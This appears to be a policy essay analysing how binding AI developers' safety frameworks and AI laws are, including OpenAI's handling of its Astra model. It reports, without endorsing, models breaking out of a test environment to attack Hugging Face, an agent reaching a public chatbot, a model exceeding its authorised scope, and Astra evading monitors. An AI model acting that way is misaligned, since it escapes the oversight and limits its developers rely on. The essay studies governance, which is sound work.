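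**The party asking did not cause the change.** Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result in *Rufo* but not all the reasoning, pointed out that someone would suffer because the new jail was too small, and it probably wouldn't be the officials who had underestimated the number of inmates and delayed construction. Refusing the sheriff's request could harm inmates in other counties' crowded jails or victims of people the county had to release early, while granting it would harm the inmates who had won the case. Refusing relief to the party at fault is a good deterrent when that party bears the loss, but if outsiders would bear it, a court may do better to grant the request and penalize the party at fault in some other way.

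In January 1937 an explosion disabled the steamship *Kingswood* in an Australian port just before she was due to load a cargo, and nobody found out why. Her owners said the explosion had frustrated the charter. The charterers said the owners had to prove they were not to blame. In 1941 the House of Lords decided for the owners, because it would be unfair to make them prove a negative about an unexplained accident. When the facts can't be known, the party with the burden of proof loses.

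That answer is tolerable between two businesses that stood to lose some money, but it would be a poor one for an AI developer that could not show whether its model was safe or dangerous. If outsiders had to prove danger before the trigger would bind, the developer would be free of its commitment as long as no one had that proof, and it would have less reason to run the tests.

**Courts grant no more relief than the change requires.** In the spring of 2020, a clothing chain had to close its shop in Chemnitz for a month because of the pandemic, and it withheld the rent for April. One German court ordered it to pay in full, and a higher court halved the rent because neither side was to blame. In January 2022, the Federal Court of Justice rejected both rulings and held that the reduction depended on how much this shop had lost, what public aid or insurance had covered, and what the tenant could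 have done to limit the damage.

The ruling follows the principle, but it requires an accounting exercise from every closed shop in Germany. By Kaplow's reasoning, a question that arises thousands of times needs a rule, and splitting the rent equally would have been a decent one. Tailoring the response makes more sense when the dispute concerns a single jail or river. Some responses also can't be divided. A developer can shorten a pause or limit who may use a model, but it can't test a release by publishing half of the model's weights.

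Someone other than the party asking to reopen the commitment must decide whether each of the four conditions is met. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that wants to leave a treaty to notify the others and normally give them at least three months to object. Hungary judged the evidence, its own part in the dispute and the remedy by itself. It announced on 19 May 1992 that the Danube treaty would end on 25 May, which gave the other side six days.

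## How firmly AI safety frameworks and AI laws bind

Like Hungary, an AI developer with a safety framework is usually the judge in its own case. It writes the framework, tests its own models, interprets the results and can revise the framework afterwards. How firmly the framework binds depends on how much of this the developer has handed to someone else and on what else the law requires.

### Who decides at OpenAI

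OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also promises to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

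OpenAI first runs automated tests. It sets in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but those scores aren't decisive. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, can ask for more, and then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to review any particular one.

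Changes to the framework go through the same process, so one person can either accept the risk of a model that has crossed a threshold or change the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, published in May 2025, was harder to change because the board had to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. Anthropic still made a major revision in 2026.

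In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise its framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November, a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

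These reviews stop work at each stage until somebody finds that it may continue, whereas a capability trigger lets work continue until somebody finds that the model has crossed a threshold. If a review is late or inconclusive, the developer therefore has to wait. But OpenAI still conducts the reviews itself, and its November post says only that the findings "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

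### What has to stop

The table compares what six developers promised in 2025 to do if they could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Four of them have since replaced the texts containing these promises.

| Developer | Version | What stops without adequate safeguards | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Release, and as a last resort training | 3.0 in 2026, which loosened its unilateral promises, then further revisions |
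| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Release at High, development too at Critical | Revision announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Release, and large-scale internal use in some areas | 3.1 in April 2026 |
| Meta | 1.1, February 2025 | Release at high risk, development too at critical risk | 2 in 2026 |
| xAI | August 2025 | Release | December 2025 and June 2026 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Release | None by September 2026 |

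Holding back a release is the easier promise to keep, because the developer can keep improving the model and using it internally. But it doesn't prevent unreleased models from causing harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had not released one of the two models.

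The frameworks also measure different things. xAI's August 2025 version set an unusually exact condition for release, that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. Anyone with the list of requests can check this, but it measures how often the model refuses, and a determined user can keep asking. Other developers' capability thresholds relate more directly to the danger but require more judgement to apply.

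### If a rival releases first

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable systems without them. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

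A sensible argument for such a clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give dangerous advice that anyone can get from a rival's unguarded model. OpenAI's model is still just as capable after the rival's release, but its safeguard achieves less.

The clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model that stops 60 percent. OpenAI could drop to 65 percent and still be more protective. If the rival then drops to 40 percent, OpenAI could drop to 45. Other developers with the same clause could also weaken their safeguards, as long as each remained more protective than some other developer.

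Two poorly guarded models are usually more dangerous than one, so the requirement not to increase the overall risk should limit OpenAI's freedom to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that requirement. The rival might repair its safeguards within a month, and Section 4.3 doesn't say when OpenAI would then have to restore its own.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause, because its advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it would not have to announce a reduction if it found the safeguards sufficient in the circumstances.

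Other developers have made similar allowances. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent measures, and that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison with rivals into its threshold by counting only catastrophic outcomes that its model would "uniquely enable". A rival's release can therefore move Meta's model back below the threshold without Meta having to announce an exception.

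### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

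The gap was widest in governance, where a framework combining the best practices would have scored 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who could make or veto the decision. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warned could let standards fall across the industry.

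The totals need to be interpreted with some care. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies, and took their standard from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this one. They scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a careful company that wrote down few commitments would score badly. The nuclear industry has also had decades to develop its practices.

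The findings about wording matter more than the scores for judging how firmly a framework binds. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise to pause when a test gives a certain result, but a company that promises only to consider pausing as appropriate can continue whatever the result and still say that it followed the framework.

### Revisions that readers can't see

A developer's reputation can hold it to a promise only if other people know what it promised. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied whether readers could tell when developers changed the promises in their safety frameworks. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven that had made revisions. The comparison covered 710 commitments, including new ones.

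Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about it.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Under a strict standard, which required the account to convey the direction of a change, 64 percent of the material changes in those eight revisions went unidentified. Under a lenient standard, which required it only to mention the kind of commitment involved, 30 percent did. The table shows six of the revisions.

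| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Unidentified, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

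Before version 3.0 of its framework, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling its pace from 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 dropped the doubling figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the change left outsiders without a base figure to check, as Schelling's aid agency did. OpenAI promised in the first version of its framework to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the second, it said only that it might do so at its discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change.

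Developers' accounts of their revisions omitted 70 percent of the weakenings but only 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since people who write changelogs may simply be keener to describe new measures. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every change for five of its revisions, but not for the large revision from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu checked one of these copies and found that it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it omitted two.

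The figures have several weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding. Zhu, the only human who coded anything independently, also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with him about which changes were material, but much less about whether the developer had identified them. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement concerned changes the account mentioned vaguely, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent one.

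The 75 percent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48 percent of all material changes. That count would overstate the strengthenings, because a new passage can also give a developer more freedom, as section 4.3 did when OpenAI added it in 2025. The coding rules also classed a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Excluding those cases lowers the 75 percent figure to 70 percent.

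### Whether the changes were justified

Zhu compared the wording of commitments, so his results don't settle whether the developers were right to change them. On his measure, dropping a promise to run a useless test counts as a weakening even if nobody is any less safe. OpenAI's changelog gives a possible example. The company had been checking safeguards by retesting the protected model's capabilities, but in 2025 it called this approach flawed and decided to assess each safeguard separately. It also gave safety drills a lower priority because it preferred continuous testing. Judging either decision would require knowing how well the old and new methods find faults.

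Some weakening was also predictable, as Karnofsky had warned, because a company that writes a policy before it understands the danger may well promise the wrong things. But people who are learning honestly should find some promises too weak and others too strict. Developers weakened existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthened them, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because they may have addressed many of the weaknesses by adding new commitments.

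Announcing a change doesn't make it justified, since a developer can openly abandon a promise for bad reasons or quietly correct a real mistake. But when a change is unannounced, outsiders can't object before the new text becomes the standard by which they judge the company. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version number, and Zhu found material changes in two of them.

### California and New York

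California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains which capability thresholds they use. The law doesn't set those thresholds or require a pause when a model reaches one.

The law adds a penalty for developers that violate their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that the fine can be up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to outweigh the value of a major release.

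A developer can also avoid the penalty by changing the framework. If the change is material, the developer has to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before a change takes effect, whereas California's 30 days come after the change. On its face, the law would let a company relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later.

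Making a framework enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. In the new document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The document contains neither the marginal-risk clause nor the promise to halt development, so the company's strongest promise is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which SB 53 may not cover.

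The second document is better in one respect, because it commits OpenAI to record its reasons when it accepts a model's risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. People who later review the decision will then know what would count as new evidence against it.

Companies may also have to answer for their safety promises under older laws. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to CBS News, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. If they succeed,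 a public assurance could bind a company even if it is not in any framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This legal trigger had a vague condition but a definite response. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they will choose their own thresholds.

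### A number in European law

The European Union's AI Act does fix a condition. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a computer performs. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about

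6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is just over the line.

The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. People outside the company therefore both set the condition and decide whether a model meets it, which isn't true of any of the developers' own triggers. The required response is milder than under those triggers, since crossing the threshold doesn't oblige anyone to stop training or delay a release.

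Anyone with the training records can check the amount of computation, but computation is only a rough measure of danger. If a better method produced the same model with half the computation, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would fall below the threshold without being any safer. The Act therefore lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology changes, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider such a designation must wait six months and give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. This is close to the test that American courts use for consent decrees, and it prevents developers from repeatedly making the same arguments.

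Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, a voluntary text published in July 2025. Signatories define their own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk, and promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code therefore fixes the response, which can include stopping development, but lets each developer set the condition that triggers it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it had to demonstrate compliance another way.

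According to Zhu, the Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the text changed. But neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a list of every commitment that changed, so a developer can satisfy both with a general explanation. Three of the revisions Zhu studied came before SB 53 took effect and five came after. Under the strict standard, developers left 60 percent of the changes unidentified in the first group and 67 percent in the second, though eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

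A signatory that wants to go ahead with a dangerous model can still rewrite its criteria until the risk counts as acceptable, but it has to send every version to the AI Office, which could compare them itself. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties under the Act.

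## AI capability thresholds that have been reached

A developer's promise to respond to a capability threshold is not tested until a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic had to act on such a promise in May 2025, and OpenAI in August 2026. Each company started without proof that its model was dangerous but could no longer rule it out, and had to decide how much of its prepared response this called for.

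### Anthropic switches on its safeguards

Anthropic's framework sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 safeguards were meant for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. They included measures to stop users from getting such help and to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Anthropic activated them for Claude Opus 4 when it released the model on 22 May 2025.

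Anthropic brought in the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had not found that the model was over the threshold. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time a few months before the decision, explained this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic had to show that its model was safe, so doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. In the *Kingswood* case, by contrast, the charterers had to prove fault, and they lost because nobody could explain the explosion on the ship.

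The trigger seems to have changed how Anthropic's staff acted. Karnofsky thinks the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to trick into giving this kind of help. The work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal, though he is unsure whether the goal was worth so much effort. He is less pleased with the effect on security. Staff disagreed about whether the standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. The company concentrated on a few measures to protect the weights and may have neglected ordinary security as a result.

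This account comes from one insider, who led the rewriting of the policy in 2026. That gave him a reason to find fault with the earlier version, so his praise for it is more persuasive than his criticism.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after the safeguards came in, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the grey zone, where a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. The company's efforts to settle the question had included a well-funded randomised trial, whose results were not yet available.

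He probably meant a trial that the research group Active Site published that month. Its researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling steps in work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

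That range includes both a model that hinders amateurs and one that more than doubles their chances of success. Only nine people finished, so the trial was unlikely to settle the question. If 6.6 percent of people succeed unaided, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Developers had also released stronger models by the time the results came out, so even a clear result would have been about older models.

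In 2023 Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's introduction to the idea included an escape clause that let a developer continue if its rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate. This clause was based on the assumption that tests would by then have shown the danger. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for its warning to persuade governments.

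A developer who is unsure how dangerous a model is may have enough reason to install safeguards but not enough to decide whether to pause. In the earlier example, proceeding with a dangerous model led to a loss of 100, and pausing a safe one led to a loss of 20. Suppose that safeguards prevent the harm completely, and that using them means a loss of 2. They are then better than doing nothing whenever the probability of danger is above 2 percent. Without adequate safeguards, the developer can only pause or proceed, and pausing is better only when that probability is above about 17 percent. Someone who thinks the probability could be anything from 5 to 30 percent should therefore install safeguards if adequate ones exist, but can't tell whether to pause if they don't.

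How long a developer stays in the grey zone depends partly on how much proof people demand. A government willing to act on a one-in-twenty chance of disaster would have enough evidence much sooner than one that waited for a demonstration. A company allowed to proceed while the answer is unclear has less reason to pay for a 640-person trial. Karnofsky expects the grey zone to last a long time for more dangerous capabilities, and thinks a company that stopped alone in the meantime would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. This was one reason he wanted Anthropic to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, which it did in February 2026.

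### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI had promised a harsher response at its highest threshold. In 2025 the company reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said these thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, without a person's help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

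The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this clause might allow work to resume before those safeguards were built. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so OpenAI has to put them in place as well as specify them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

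### From 7 August to 3 September 2026

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded from their latest tests that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and described what followed in its August post on pacing and in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was not involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

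| Date | What OpenAI had found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra "may" be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would change the framework |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
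| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | As on 1 September | Began releasing Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers |

The Critical finding rested on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether models can write attacks exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

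OpenAI's reason for pausing for two weeks is less clear. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told reporters that day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen the systems it trained models on. If the attack was the reason, OpenAI might have paused even without a threshold, so the pause is weak evidence that the trigger worked.

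### The case that the trigger held

OpenAI began to restrict work on Astra 25 days before it announced that the model was Critical, although the halt clause applies only to models that have reached that level. It also postponed its largest run until the new requirements were in place. OpenAI reported that these measures delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly a fifth.

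The clause doesn't set a minimum length for the halt. If OpenAI could specify and build adequate safeguards in three weeks, it was entitled to resume then. Stopping work that failed the new security requirements while allowing work that met them also served the clause's purpose of preventing anyone from developing a dangerous model without protection. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) took this view at the time, reporting that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

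Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that pacing means developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. In her view, it does not mean a fixed delay.

### The case that OpenAI reopened it

OpenAI never stopped developing Astra, but decided task by task what could continue. On 18 August it said that some of the model's training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. It said it had "defined and started implementing" these requirements over the preceding weeks. If OpenAI had not finished specifying a Critical standard by 7 August, the clause called for a complete halt to development until it had.

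Some outsiders had expected more. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 text, interpreted critical capability as "do not train further" and suggested reverting to an earlier version of the model or even deleting it. The framework itself is less strict and lets work resume once the safeguards are good enough. Forlini reported more simply that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical, but she treated the finding as settled two weeks before OpenAI did.

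OpenAI could answer that the clause did not apply in August because the company had found only that Astra might be Critical. That reading fits the wording but leaves the clause with almost no effect. OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the official halt ended as soon as it began. The large run, which was for future versions of Astra, had restarted four days earlier. A developer that declares a model Critical only once its safeguards are ready will never have to halt, however much work it does on the model before then.

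OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was doing so now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds it had imagined. The update OpenAI had expected to make beforehand had not appeared, and on 1 September the words "Preparedness Framework" in its *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version.

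OpenAI had warned people to expect revisions, and its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had called itself "a living document" from the start. But OpenAI had foreseen a model like Astra when it wrote a clause about a model that could attack well-defended systems. Astra's arrival met the trigger's condition and gave no new reason to doubt the response. The attack on Hugging Face was new evidence, and it supported more caution. If OpenAI's revision turns out to be stricter than the old text, reopening the text will have done little harm, but nobody outside the company could know in August whether it would be stricter.

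The two readings differ mainly over when the clause took effect. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI reopened it by pausing only partially instead of halting. If it applied only from 1 September, OpenAI complied with it immediately. Anthropic had faced the same choice in 2025 and brought in its full response because it could not rule out the danger. That response was much less disruptive for Anthropic than a halt would have been for OpenAI, since Anthropic could release its model at once.

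### Who judged, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI made every finding in the table, and its framework leaves the final decision to its leadership. Accounts differ on who was doing the underlying assessments by then. On 17 August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it the next day and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now covered these subjects. Axios also lists several recent departures, including the head of safety systems.

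Outsiders could check some of the evidence for the Critical finding. For example, once OpenAI reported the two new software flaws Astra had found, the software's makers could confirm that they were real. Outsiders had much less information about the halt. Only OpenAI knew which Astra tasks continued in August, and it described its requirements in general terms, with examples, so nobody else could have tested a given task against them.

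The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient was the hardest to verify. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, and that other protections backed up these refusals. The framework does not specify a sufficient refusal rate. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

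OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A developer that only wanted to justify a release might have left this out, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI to weigh the problem against the benefits.

On 7 August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Such tests do not establish whether OpenAI has kept its promises, and the framework does not assign that judgement to anyone outside the company. According to OpenAI (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, agreed to assess how the models had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. That assessment was separate from the Critical finding. The federal government's review process was voluntary, and its details were still not public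 in August.

The framework's wording had already caused one such dispute. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore California's new AI safety law, by releasing a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). Such an accusation is hard to prove or refute when only the company can say what its framework requires.

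### Restraint that no threshold required

In September, after an agent in a training run got access to a public chatbot, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, stopping more work than it had in August. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's later proposal for shared limits, says the company acknowledged that the suspension put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

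In both cases, the new evidence was about how the models behaved, and neither involved a model crossing a capability threshold for the first time. The framework covers such evidence, but loosely. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It may not release a High or Critical model, or continue developing a Critical one, unless the safeguards are sufficient.

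The framework arguably required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, assuming the model was at least as capable as Astra and its tendency to exceed its authority left too much risk. It may also have required OpenAI to stop training any Critical model whose safeguards had failed. But both requirements are standards in Kaplow's sense, and OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It could have repaired the fault, judged the remaining risk acceptable and continued without breaking any definite rule. OpenAI wrote in November that it pauses training or holds models back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which describes a judgement and doesn't mention a threshold.

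OpenAI adopted one definite trigger in August, on a much smaller scale. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty is enough to trigger a pause, as it was enough to trigger safeguards at Anthropic. A rule like this can stop individual training runs often and with little disruption, but it doesn't set a condition for stopping all of them.

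Anthropic's behaviour was also hard to predict from its written commitments. In August it said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Later it delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom.

These pauses suggest that a company will sometimes give up more than its triggers clearly require. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI's August effort was legitimate and that even more researchers would have left without it. He also told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally. Staff who threaten to leave can restrain a company without any written threshold, but only while they are hard to replace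 and know what the company is doing. The company can also end a discretionary pause whenever it chooses.

### Commitments that nobody wrote down

Some critics think the disputes over wording miss a larger failure. They argue that a careful person writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might well have said that developers should stop if an AI model appeared to deceive people or to feign agreement with its makers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and the companies have carried on. The critics conclude that developers should act as if they had made such a commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. They think developers should pause if a model looks dangerous, even if it hasn't definitely met the condition.

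The argument is useful because it helps people notice gradual change. Each new model is only slightly more worrying than the last, so people who compare it with its predecessor may never see a reason to stop. They might see one if they compared it with what they feared six years ago. The hormone trial's board did something similar when it said how it would respond to invented results before it had any real ones.

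But the critics, unlike the board, are answering after the fact. Someone who already knows what models have done can easily write a 2020 commitment that those models have broken, just as someone who knew about the rats' tumours could have written a rule that banned saccharin. The imagined author might also have been wrong about what the behaviour meant. In 2020 she would have pictured a model that deceived people in pursuit of its own plans, and she might not have wanted to halt an industry over a model that did so in an artificial test. Requiring researchers to agree before resuming would also give any determined minority of them a veto.

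Promises that companies wrote down are a fairer test. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could develop a model further only if the model's risk after safeguards was High or lower, and could release it only if that risk was Medium or lower. Astra's abilities were Critical, but the 2023 rule depended on the risk remaining after safeguards, which OpenAI would also have measured.

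## The dispute over Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

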